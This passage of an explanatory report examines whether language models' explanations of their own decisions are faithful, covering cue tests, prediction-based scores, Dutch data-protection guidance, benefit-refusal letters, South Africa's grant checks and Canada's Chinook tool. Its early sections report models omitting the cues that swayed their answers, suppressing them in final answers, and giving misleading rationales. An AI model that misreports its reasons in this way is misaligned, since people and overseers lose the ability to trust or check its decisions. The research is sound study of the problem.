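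Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). It used six kinds of cue with exam questions, some of them at graduate level. By Young's account, when a cue had swayed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning texts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not a sign of faithfulness. Further training that rewarded the models for correct results made their reasoning texts only modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off.

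### Twelve newer models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They came from nine developers, and the newest was from early 2026. He asked each model 498 questions, once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. The cues switched between 20% and 45% of answers to the suggested option, depending on the model. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each explanation presented the cue as something the answer depended on. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an average of about 70%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful than smaller ones.

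The results also varied with the kind of cue. Young left out one kind, reordering the answer options, because it added no text that could be mentioned in an explanation and seldom worked.

| Cue in the prompt | Explanations that gave it as a reason |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question's data mark this option as correct | 69.9% |
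| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The cue about an earlier conversation is most like the clerk's note. If the result carried over to car hire, which nobody has shown, the applicant would learn about the note in about a third of the cases it decided. This low rate does not make the cue the most harmful, because it changed the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs. About 420 explanations left out its influence, compared with about 670 of the 3,232 explanations for answers changed by the stolen answer key.

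These percentages depend heavily on how the explanations are marked. Young also used a second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases first and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The average under this procedure was 82.6%. The rate for the professor cue rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, moving it from second lowest to highest. Probably many explanations mentioned the professor ("A professor favours C, but let me work it out") and then argued for C as if independently. A phrase search counts that as disclosure, but a stricter judge may not. The earlier-conversation cue stayed near the bottom under both procedures. Young compared the results of the two procedures but did not have people mark a sample.

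The results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much a study's design matters. The model acknowledged the cue that changed its answer 74.8% of the time in Young's study and 39% of the time in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference comes from his blunter cues, a possible update to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgment. Even at the higher rate, about one explanation in four did not mention what changed the answer.

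A customer would probably see only the model's final answer, not the reasoning before it. Young searched both texts for keywords and found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it. Another possible explanation is that the models were prompted to select exactly one answer, and a short answer has little room for disclosures. Either way, the reasoning text may mention the clerk's note, but the car-hire applicant won't see this if the firm keeps that text to itself.

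Young also cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. An office could easily miss such omissions, because staff tend to look hard at an explanation only when the decision seems wrong.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might give a well-argued yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

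An organisation can run a simpler check by asking the model what change to the input would reverse its answer, making that change, and running the model again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used consistency checks like this and found that faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks that self-explanations cannot generally be trusted. It also found no reason to trust free-form explanations that cannot be checked this way, and the car-hire firm's letter could easily be one of those.

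### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues think that cue tests measure the wrong thing and will soon stop working. The tests count only the cases in which a cue changes the model's answer. If a cue changes a better model's answers to only 2 questions out of 100, the model's score rests on two explanations. They call this the vanishing signal problem. Young's open-weight models clearly did not have this problem, since the cues still changed at least a fifth of their answers, but his cues were unusually explicit.

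Their alternative starts from what a reader wants an explanation for. If a model's account of its decision is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then pick another patient from the same medical dataset who differs in at most two respects, perhaps only in age. An observer who knows the first answer guesses what the model will decide about the second patient, and then guesses again after reading the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

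> Score = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. Perfect prediction would score 100%, useless explanations would score zero, and a negative score would mean the explanations misled the observer overall.

They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and stayed positive when they used the reasoning text instead of the explanation written for the user. The gains in accuracy look smaller, at 4 to 11 percentage points, because the observers were already right most of the time. All the observers were language models too, so the experiment does not show that a car-hire customer would predict any better after reading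 his letter.

Any sensible explanation might help a reader predict a model's other decisions, whoever wrote it. A letter that mentions a short licence history would lead most readers to expect refusals for other new drivers, even if its author had not made the decision. Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing each explanation with one written by a different company's model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five model families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

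The comparison also supports the sceptic. For the Claude models, the score was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with an outsider's. Across the five families, the outsider's explanation kept between 88% and 95% of the benefit. A writer with no access to the decision could therefore supply most of what made these explanations useful. Models may well decide on grounds that any competent reader would guess, in which case an explanation will usually be right even if it is only a good guess.

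Some explanations made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it, which happened in 5% to 15% of cases depending on the model. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It carried straight on and explained that, with the numbers equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. A reader would expect it to do the same if the sexes were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

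Average scores ranged from 6% on the ethical dilemmas to 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. In an income-prediction task, the misleading explanations involved education and occupation more than race or sex. The researchers take this as evidence that models mostly have difficulty putting complicated reasoning into words, rather than concealing bias. They may be right, but an unstated factor does the same harm to the person it counts against, whatever the reason it was left out.

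### Why both findings can be true

Suppose the car-hire firm's model does decide mainly on how long people have held their licences, and cites this in every letter. Observers correctly predict its decisions on 80 of 100 similar applications without the letters and 90 with them, for a score of 50%. None of these applications contains a clerk's note. The firm then takes 100 applications that the model accepted and adds a note about an earlier refusal to each. The model now refuses 12 of them, and all 12 letters cite the licence rather than the note, so it scores zero on the cue test.

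Mayne and colleagues varied the ordinary facts of each case, such as a patient's age or an employee's salary, to measure how well explanations convey a model's usual criteria. The cue tests measure whether an explanation reveals one influence that should not decide the answer. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Mayne and colleagues also note that their positive result is an average, and warn that it may not give enough assurance where an organisation needs a guarantee about the worst case.

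The two results therefore matter to different people. Someone choosing between hire firms could benefit from explanations that are right about a firm's usual criteria. Those explanations would not help a man who suspects that an old refusal still counts against him, because he wants to know whether the model departed from the usual criteria in his own case. None of these results covers a model released after early 2026.

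### Credit for a good story

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, considers a related problem, language models that explain why people make their choices. A model might predict that a woman will turn down a bet and attribute her choice to fearing losses more than she values gains. Wang distinguishes between predicting her choice, producing a believable rationale for it, and identifying what drove it. Evidence for the first two is not evidence for the third, even when one result seems to show all three. The prediction may rest on patterns in what people usually choose, and the rationale may come from psychology textbooks.

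Wang's test for the stronger claim is whether a weaker system could have produced the same evidence. That system might combine a program that predicts choices without explaining them with another that makes up a suitable story. If readers find its stories just as convincing, their approval shows only that both systems write well. The researcher also has to state beforehand what the explanation is meant to get right. Testing a claim about what someone attended to requires evidence such as eye movements. If the claim is about fear of losses, the researcher needs to change what counts as a loss and see whether the choice changes.

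The same reasoning applies to a model's account of its own decision. Even if customers and lawyers rate the car-hire firm's letters highly, the firm should give a second model only the application and the verdict, ask it for a letter, and have that letter rated too. If the scores match, the firm has learned nothing from them about why it refused anyone. The swap by Mayne and colleagues comes close to this test, though it measured prediction rather than approval. By Wang's standard, self-explanations deserve limited credit for beating the outsider, because their lead was only 2 to 4 points.

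Wang thinks rationales have some value, since they can communicate a possible reason or suggest something to test. For example, if a letter cites the licence, the firm can check that claim before sending the letter.

### People invent reasons too

People do not pass these tests reliably either. In the 1970s the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported an experiment very similar to the cue test, in which shoppers picked the best of several pairs of stockings laid out in a row. All the pairs were identical. The shoppers tended to favour the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice.

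In a later experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. They then used sleight of hand to give some of them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. Most didn't notice the switch, and some praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Wang concludes that people may lack direct access to what shaped their judgments and can argue convincingly for choices they never made. If we accept people's reasons despite this, it can seem unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard.

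This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect faithfulness from a machine, but it gives an institution little reason to rely on a machine's explanation of itself. The psychologists could tell that the reasons were invented because they controlled the situation and knew what had happened. Nobody would defend a refusal by saying that the official sincerely believed her explanation of it. When the reasons matter, we compare her explanation with her emails and her treatment of other customers, and a tribunal can question her. Wang notes that even in research, people's reports about their own thinking are useful only under assumptions about how people produce them.

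Ten clerks who misunderstand their own motives will probably do so in different ways, and one may notice what another is doing. But if a firm uses one model for every file, the same note will have the same hidden influence wherever it appears. The letters could still give different reasons, such as one customer's licence and another's address, so someone who handled the complaints one at a time would see no pattern.

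A stated reason also commits a person in a way it does not commit a model. If a manager tells a customer that the firm never rents to drivers with less than two years' experience, her staff will expect her to refuse the next such driver too. GPT-5.2 stated a principle against taking active measures, then abandoned it when the researchers asked about the reverse case. The firm could write the two-year rule into the model's instructions, but then the rule would be the firm's own, and the firm could tell customers about it without asking the model.

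Readers may believe a bad explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which people found a model's explanations of its own answers persuasive even though the answers were wrong. They would rather have professionals treat a model's reasons as arguments to weigh. A doctor could ask a model for the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, then decide for herself. The source of the arguments matters less in this case because she can check them against the patient, whereas the car-hire customer has nothing to check the letter against.

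### The Dutch draft

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on how organisations must explain automated decisions under the GDPR. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), a report on a marketing news site, the authority does not accept a language model's account of itself as a valid explanation, because a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. Its example is a model that answers "3" when asked for the root of 9 and then explains that 3 multiplied by itself makes 9, which describes the answer and not the system.

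The multiplication example is well chosen, because the model's sentence would justify the answer equally well if the model had memorised it or copied it from a note. The general claim is harder to accept in full, because Mayne and colleagues found signs that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But this advantage is small and holds only on average, so an applicant can't rely on it to judge whether his own letter is true. The authority's conclusion therefore seems sound, even if its argument is slightly overstated.

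Under the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines, a person who asks about a decision should learn which of their data counted as factors, how much weight those factors had, what intermediate steps the algorithm took and how the data relate to the outcome (Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, 2026). This is more specific than the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied", but consistent with it. A language model can write a paragraph under each of these headings, but those paragraphs would not be evidence of how the decision was made.

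A Finnish man asked why a lender had automatically refused him a loan, and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A language model that had picked up the same pattern could have produced a reasonable-sounding letter that attributed the refusal to his finances. To find out what made the difference, the lender would have to change his recorded sex or language and run the application again.

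Even that may not satisfy the authority. PPC Land reports that the authority thinks no current technique explains the most opaque models well enough for automated decisions, and that an organisation must work out, before deploying such a model, whether it will be able to meet its duty to explain. Applied strictly, this view could stop the car-hire firm from letting a language model decide alone. A firm that put a member of staff in charge of the decision would fall outside these rules only if that person was meaningfully involved.

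The authority took comments until 26 May 2026 and said in its workshop notice that it would publish the finished guidance later that year. The draft's objection is to a model that explains its own decision, and is weaker against one that only puts into words a decision made by a separate set of rules. Herrewijnen and colleagues favour using language models to translate faithful but technical explanations into plain language, provided the wording is checked, because the model may still leave out a cause or invent one.

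## Letters telling people why a benefit was refused

Agencies decide many applications for public benefits using fixed rules. A program can compare an applicant's income, savings and household with the legal limits and get an exact answer, but the rules may fill many pages, and the applicant has probably never read them. The agency could give the rules, the application and the result to a language model, which would play no part in the decision. The model would write her a letter explaining in ordinary words which rule led to the refusal and what she might do about it. An applicant who understood her refusal could correct a mistake, change her circumstances, or drop a hopeless claim.

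*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested how well language models write letters explaining why a benefit was refused. Its main finding is that a letter can give a true reason and still lead the applicant to do something useless.

### A family refused twice

In one test case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its income is low enough, but its net assets exceed the $100,000 limit and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact disqualifies it under the federal rules. Gemma-4-12B, a small model that anyone can download, received the rules and the application. It wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation.

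In response, the family might spend some of its savings to bring its assets under the limit, then apply again. The housing authority would then refuse the new application because the family owns a home, leaving the family with less money and still no new place to live.

The explanation was faithful, since the asset rule did apply and was enough for a refusal. Yet it fails the usual test, which is to change the cited fact and see whether the decision changes. The family would still have been refused if it had only lowered its assets or only sold the home. By that test neither fact caused the refusal, which is absurd. The test works when one fact decides a case, but not when several facts would each have been enough.

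### Touching every reason

Arunkumar calls the missing property "recourse validity". An explanation has it if changing only the facts it cites could turn the refusal into an approval. Changing what the applicant asked for does not count, so telling a student who wanted one grant that she could have applied for another gives her no recourse.

In symbols, let x be the application and D the rules, which return either Allow or Deny. Let Δ (delta) be the set of facts that the explanation cites and that the applicant could change without asking for something else. Then:

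> RV = 1 if some application y, identical to x except in the facts in Δ, gives D(y) = Allow. Otherwise RV = 0.

For the letter about assets, Δ contains only the assets, so every possible y is the same family with the same home but a different amount of money. D returns Deny for all of them, so RV = 0. A letter that cited both the assets and the home would score 1, because the rules grant the benefit to a family with $50,000 and no home.

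An agency can tell from the rules which letters will fail before anyone writes one. Call a set of facts a reason if it guarantees a refusal whatever else is in the application, and if no smaller part of it would. The family's refusal has two reasons, {assets} and {home}. The general result is:

> RV = 1 exactly when Δ shares at least one fact with every reason.

If the letter mentions no fact from one of the reasons for refusal, the applicant can change everything it mentions and that reason will still guarantee a refusal. If the letter mentions at least one fact from every reason, the facts it leaves out don't contain a complete reason. They therefore can't guarantee a refusal, and some change to the mentioned facts must lead to approval. Arunkumar adapts this argument from a known result about formal explanations and doesn't claim it as new theory.

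A reason can contain more than one fact. Leaving the rest of the file aside, the low income and the recent move in the thirty-point example form one reason, {income, move}, and a letter that cites either fact mentions part of that reason. For the housing family, however, each fact is a reason by itself. Reasons can also overlap. If a computer system refuses a user for {role, document type} and for {role, location}, a new role may remove both reasons.

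### Seven sets of rules and twenty models

Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Three cover food assistance (SNAP), public housing and federal student aid in the United States, and the other four control access to computer systems. Each program reduces an application to a few facts, each with a few possible values, so a computer can try every combination. The public housing rules have 2,304 combinations. Of these, 2,292 lead to refusal, 2,204 of them for at least two reasons. These figures count combinations, not families, and real applicants probably have fewer reasons for refusal than a random combination does.

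In six of the seven systems, between 95% and 100% of refusals with several reasons had no reason that would have given recourse if cited alone. The exception was a set of permissions for a code-sharing site, where all the reasons shared a fact about the user's role.

The test used 420 refusals, 60 from each system, half with one reason and half with several. Twenty models explained them, from small downloadable ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, though the larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. Each model answered every prompt five times, and different versions of the instructions brought the total to 141,750 explanations. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program worked out whether changing them could reverse the decision. Arunkumar also labelled 200 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated result for 95% of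 them.

An agency might start checking its letters by asking whether the reasons in them are true. Arunkumar measured how well this check separates useful explanations, which cite something the applicant could change to succeed, from useless ones. Given one of each, the check would score the useful one higher 50% of the time by chance. For refusals with one reason, it did so 93% of the time with the small models' explanations. For refusals with several reasons, it did so 49% of the time. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% cited nothing the applicant could change to succeed, rising to 79% for one model, Gemma-3-12B.

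The models differed a great deal on refusals with several reasons:

| Models | Explanations that offered a way out |
|---|---|
| 11 small open-weight models | 23% to 70% |
| 4 mid-sized open-weight models | 44% to 97% |
| 4 open-weight models, run again with more reasoning | 89% to 99% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92% to 99% |

Even the commercial models did worse when an application was refused for many reasons. With four or more separate reasons, they gave the applicant a way to overcome the refusal in 84% of cases on average, and the weakest model did so in 76%. Extra reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 93% on these cases, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only to 78%.

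### Better instructions

The standard instructions asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, which doesn't suit a letter to a family. The results therefore probably understate how well the small models would do in a benefits office. When Arunkumar asked for an explanation addressed to the applicant, at whatever length it needed, most of the small models improved, by about 14 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came from the extra length.

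Adding a one-sentence request for every rule behind the refusal helped more. All 14 open-weight models that had scored below 90% improved by 14 to 61 points. The commercial models had less room to improve and gained at most 5 points. The small models' explanations became longer, citing 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and more of those facts were irrelevant. This is a drawback, because a letter that listed everything in the file would have perfect recourse validity without being useful to anyone.

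For the three models Arunkumar tried, asking the model to tell the applicant exactly what would have to change made almost no difference. They did best, averaging 95%, when a program worked out all the reasons and the models only put them into words. When Gemma-4-31B, the strongest of the open-weight models, was shown the application and the verdict but not the rules, its score dropped from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on the housing cases, because it could only guess at a sensible ground for refusal.

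Recourse validity is also a generous measure, because a letter passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even if it recommends a different change. Arunkumar therefore reran the applications with exactly the changes that the models proposed. In letters to the applicant, the models' advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, though 37% to 95% of the same letters had recourse validity. A language model picked the proposed changes out of the letters, and nobody checked that step by hand.

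Some applicants have no recourse. In 86% of the housing program's combinations of several reasons for refusal, facts that the applicant can't reasonably change are enough for a refusal. The most helpful letter in such a case would warn the applicant not to sell her home for the sake of the application. Arunkumar did not measure whether the models give such warnings.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and it uses imaginary applicants and simplified rules. The food-assistance program covers only people who live alone and is based on regulations that have not caught up with recent legislation. An agency therefore cannot use any of the percentages to estimate how many people would get bad advice. The main point depends much less on the sample, because a letter that gives only one of two separate reasons must fail no matter who writes it. An official in a hurry or a lender choosing the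 "principal reasons" for its notice could make the same mistake.

Arunkumar recommends that benefit letters name every reason for a refusal, or at least warn that there are others. A family applying for housing could lose months of benefits if the letter gives only some of the reasons. Such families don't pose the danger found in computer security, where full disclosure might help an intruder probe the rules.

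### A second model as checker

An agency that sends thousands of letters might have a second model check them. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when a correct decision comes with an incomplete justification. In its opening example, an insurer's rules lead to a claim being rejected, and two explanations reach that result. The first gives a missed deadline as the reason, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The second accounts for the waiver and gives the reason that the policy did not cover the loss. A claimant who received the first explanation could prove they had a waiver, but the claim would still be rejected.

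The researchers collected 86,784 answers from six models to questions about policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball transactions. They compared each answer with the conditions, rules and evidence the source material required. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete justifications. The rate ranged from about a quarter for the best model to more than three quarters for the worst. The true figures may be lower, because when people reviewed 360 of the automatic labels, they found that the automatic labelling had recognised only 78.5% of the complete justifications.

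Zhao and colleagues then had 17 existing evaluators, including language models used as judges, score the correct answers without seeing the requirements. The best evaluator ranked a complete justification above an incomplete one only 57.69% of the time, where chance is 50%. A model they trained for the purpose reached 69.24%, but it would still let many bad letters through.

Arunkumar's three AI judges were much better at identifying useful explanations when the question changed. When they were asked whether an explanation's reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two marks, and whether an explanation showed how to get the request approved made little difference to the marks. When they were asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna ranked the useful explanation higher 97% of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92% of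 the time, and Qwen3.8-27B only 67% of the time.

Completeness and recourse are different properties, so these results are consistent. In Arunkumar's study, 23% of the explanations that offered recourse were incomplete. A complete explanation may offer no recourse, for example if it rests on the applicant's citizenship. An agency should therefore ask the checking model about the outcome, but it can only tell how well the model checks by comparing its answers with the exact ones. If the agency has the rules in a program, it can get the exact answers anyway and may not need the checking model.

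### "Alternative income source identified"

South Africa has run an automated benefit on a far larger scale since May 2020. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to working-age adults with little or no income, and about 8 million people receive it. Software compares each applicant's details with government records, such as the tax, unemployment insurance and student aid registers, and checks how much money has come into the applicant's bank account.

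The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) gives refused applicants reasons in standard phrases. HeraldLIVE's *Nine reasons why your R350 Covid-19 social relief of distress grant* (2021) lists the phrases used when SASSA turned down more than 3.7 million applications for a single month. One was "Alternative income source identified", which meant that money had come into the applicant's account, according to SASSA's own table of meanings in SAPeople's *SRD grant*. Another was "Registered at SARS for PAYE". SARS is the tax authority, and PAYE is the system by which employers deduct income tax. SARS's *FAQ* for unemployed people who had received this answer says that SASSA sets the criteria, and tells them to email SASSA if the information is wrong.

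The phrases probably gave the real reason for each refusal, which was a deposit or an entry in a register. But the record could be wrong. In June 2020 the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) announced that it had updated the unemployment-insurance data and could pay people it had previously refused. Telling those people that their names were on the register would have shown them where the mistake was, but only the government could correct it.

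Bank deposits caused a different problem. Suppose a woman with no job receives R900 from her brother to buy their mother's medicine. The income limit is R624 a month, so she fails the bank check. She reads that SASSA has identified an alternative income source, with no date or amount, so she has to guess which payment it means. Her most reliable recourse is to ask her brother to bring cash next time. That would get her the grant but would not make the test any more sensible. She would do better to show SASSA what the money was for.

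A language model with access to her record could explain the refusal much better than the standard phrase. It could name the deposit, compare it with the limit and mention any other check she had failed. She would need to know about the other checks because proving that the R900 was for medicine would not help her if an old job also kept her on the tax register. But even a perfect letter would have been of little use to her under the grant's rules on appeals.

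### An appeal without new evidence

The regulations gave an applicant 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal, but provided that she "may not submit any evidence or information" that she had not given SASSA when she applied. Judge Leonard Twala (2025) noted in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that the online application form did not let people upload anything it did not ask for. The woman with the R900 deposit would therefore learn what she needed to prove when it was too late to submit the evidence.

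The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in the High Court in Pretoria. The institute says that 79 grant applicants supported the case with affidavits. The National Treasury answered that a scheme of this size needs protection against fraud and that no other method could show an individual's income as reliably as a bank check. Anyone the checks excluded by mistake could appeal, but the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow and should allow further evidence.

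Twala agreed that a large public benefit needs safeguards, but held on 23 January 2025 that these safeguards were unreasonable and kept out people who were entitled to the grant. He made several orders that affect what a refusal can mean and what an applicant can do about it:

- "Income" covers only money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. "Financial support" covers only regular money that she has a legal right to receive.
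- The regulations that allowed the database checks and the bank checks are invalid.
- Applicants may use new evidence on appeal. Twala achieved this by deleting the word "not" from the regulation.
- People must be able to apply at SASSA's offices as well as online.

Under these definitions, the brother's R900 is not income. "Alternative income source identified" would still faithfully explain why the software refused her, but it would no longer justify the refusal. Twala also called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's databases up to date. He did not object to questions on the application form about how people support themselves and how much money they received in the past month, including gifts. SASSA may collect that information but may not treat every payment as income.

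None of the order's 20 paragraphs concerns how SASSA words its refusals. Twala also did not accept that a wider appeal would fix everything, because he thought the delay between an application and an appeal would harm applicants. This is a strong point when the benefit is meant to pay for food, since applicants need to eat while they wait, even if clear reasons and a fair appeal can eventually get them the money.

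Nobody knows how many people the checks wrongly excluded. The claimants relied on a 2021 report, but its false-rejection rate of 35% was an estimate based on the age of the employment data and turnover in the labour market. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the claimants later told the appeal court that the databases had an error rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. The 99% failure rate can't show by itself how many refusals were wrong, because an appeal that bars new evidence would reject most people whether or not the original decisions were right.

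The fall in the number of recipients is also hard to interpret. The legal scholar Gaffley blames the updated digital process for a drop to 5.6 million successful applicants in 2022. According to Twala's judgment, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April of that year, but the April regulations also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. Some of those who lost the grant would have exceeded the new limit even if every record had been correct.

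Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal because the case was complex and serious (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The judges reserved judgment, and on 25 November the government was still waiting for it. By then the government had extended the grant until March 2028 and put off a decision on the permanent scheme meant to replace it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The Treasury did not want that scheme to go further until the court had ruled on the checks.

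## Standard refusal notes in Canadian immigration decisions

In Canada, an immigration officer decides whether to refuse a visitor, student or worker, but one function of a program called Chinook is to generate notes that explain the refusal. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department, built Chinook in Microsoft Excel. South Africa's refusal phrases, by contrast, come from software that has compared an applicant's records with the rules.

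Officers handle very many applications, and many refusals rest on the same few grounds. Ready-made sentences let an officer give every refused applicant some reasons, use the same words for the same ground, and leave a written record for a court. Without them, a hurried officer might write less. But an officer can insert a standard sentence just as quickly without having read the file properly.

### From spreadsheet to refusal note

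Much of what outsiders know about Chinook comes from an affidavit by Andie Daponte, an IRCC director who helped create it. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports that immigration officers and technical staff wrote the first version together. In *Chinook and Canadian immigration*, the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association writes that officers can pull in the details of many applications at once, review them, record decisions and generate notes in a fraction of the time this used to take. The law firm BCF (2024) writes that IRCC has used the tool since 2018 and that officers often have only a few minutes for each application.

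Officers choose the wording of their notes. When they open Chinook, they see a message saying that the notes generator is for "general bona fide refusals" and that they should write an individual note if the generated one does not reflect their reasons, according to the affidavit quoted by the legal blog Meurrens on Immigration. An officer who follows this instruction works out her reasons before looking for sentences that fit, but one in a hurry could accept the sentences offered without working out her own reasons.

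IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, states that Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions and contains no artificial intelligence. Officers enter the keywords that flag a suspicious trend or an urgent case such as a wedding. In December 2020, the department studied a sample of its overseas offices and found that Chinook made them 18–30% more efficient. IRCC adds that officers review applications as thoroughly as before, but measuring speed can't show whether they do.

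The department's description of the technology seems right. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) separates hand-coded systems, whose rules people write, from systems that learn from data. A spreadsheet that prints a stored sentence when an officer selects it is hand-coded. Repetitive wording is therefore no sign that AI wrote a refusal and, if anything, suggests a template.

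IRCC does use systems separate from Chinook, some developed with AI, to sort visa applications before an officer opens them. IRCC's 2025 briefing note, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, states that these systems cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal, and that the department trains officers not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse. Applicants have little chance of checking this. A lawyer told Jagannathan, in *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted their applications, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether it played a role.

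### The Vavilov standard

An applicant can ask the Federal Court to review a refusal, but the judge does not decide the application again. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court of Canada decision, the judge normally asks whether the refusal was reasonable, starting from the officer's reasons.

A reasonable decision rests on a coherent chain of reasoning that the facts and the law can support. The Supreme Court looks for "justification, transparency and intelligibility" and requires that the reasoning "adds up". But the judge may not reweigh the evidence except in unusual circumstances, and the applicant must show a flaw serious enough to make the whole decision unreasonable. The Federal Court (2023) quoted these passages at length in *Haghshenas*, a case about a work permit. It also repeated the presumption, which helps the department, that an officer has reviewed all the evidence unless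 somebody shows otherwise.

Visa officers can meet the standard with very little text, because judges take the officers' workload into account. Officers still have to set out the main steps of their reasoning and respond to the applicant's most important points.

### Two study plans

Abigail Ocran, from Ghana, wanted to take a two-year business diploma in Calgary. An officer refused her application in December 2020, writing among other things that her "proposed studies are not reasonable given their career path". The Federal Court upheld the refusal in *Ocran* (2022). Justice Andrew Little agreed with her that the officer had mentioned some facts about her schooling and work without explaining why they led to that conclusion. He also found that the officer had wrongly counted her lack of foreign travel against her. He considered neither fault serious enough to overturn the refusal, because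 her own account of her career plans was vague and the officer's other grounds were sound.

Kimia Khosravi, from Iran, had trained as an engineer and taken an MBA before leaving engineering to work in tourism. She applied for a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management, explaining that she planned to build and run a resort hotel on her family's land. An officer refused her application because she had already studied at a higher level, the course appeared redundant, and taking it was not reasonable given its cost. In *Khosravi*, the Federal Court (2023) quashed the refusal and sent the application to a different officer. Justice Sébastien Grammond described the reasons as three boilerplate sentences that often recur in such decisions. Her earlier degrees had nothing to do with hotels, so the officer needed to explain, "perhaps in one sentence", why the course was redundant.

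| | Ocran | Khosravi |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's view of the course | Not reasonable given her career path | Redundant given her studies and job |
| Did the officer explain why? | No, though the note mentions some facts | No |
| Applicant's own plan | Vague about her goals | Specific, with a hotel to build |
| Result | Little upheld the refusal | Grammond quashed it |

The two notes have much the same weakness, and the cases differ mostly in the applicants' files. Little and Grammond may also differ in strictness, but the file matters under Grammond's own account of the law too. Five days before *Khosravi*, he decided *Safarian*, about an Iranian engineer who wanted to take an MBA in Canada. There the Federal Court (2023) accepted that officers may use boilerplate, provided the judge can see that they considered the facts of the case, so whether a standard sentence is reasonable can depend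 on the file.

His point applies to a sentence in both *Safarian* and *Ocran*, where the officers wrote that they were "not satisfied that the proposed studies would be a reasonable expense". The court accepted the sentence in *Ocran* but not in *Safarian*, because Grammond thought a Western MBA had obvious benefits for Safarian and the officer had given no specific reason to think otherwise.

### What a judge can and can't detect

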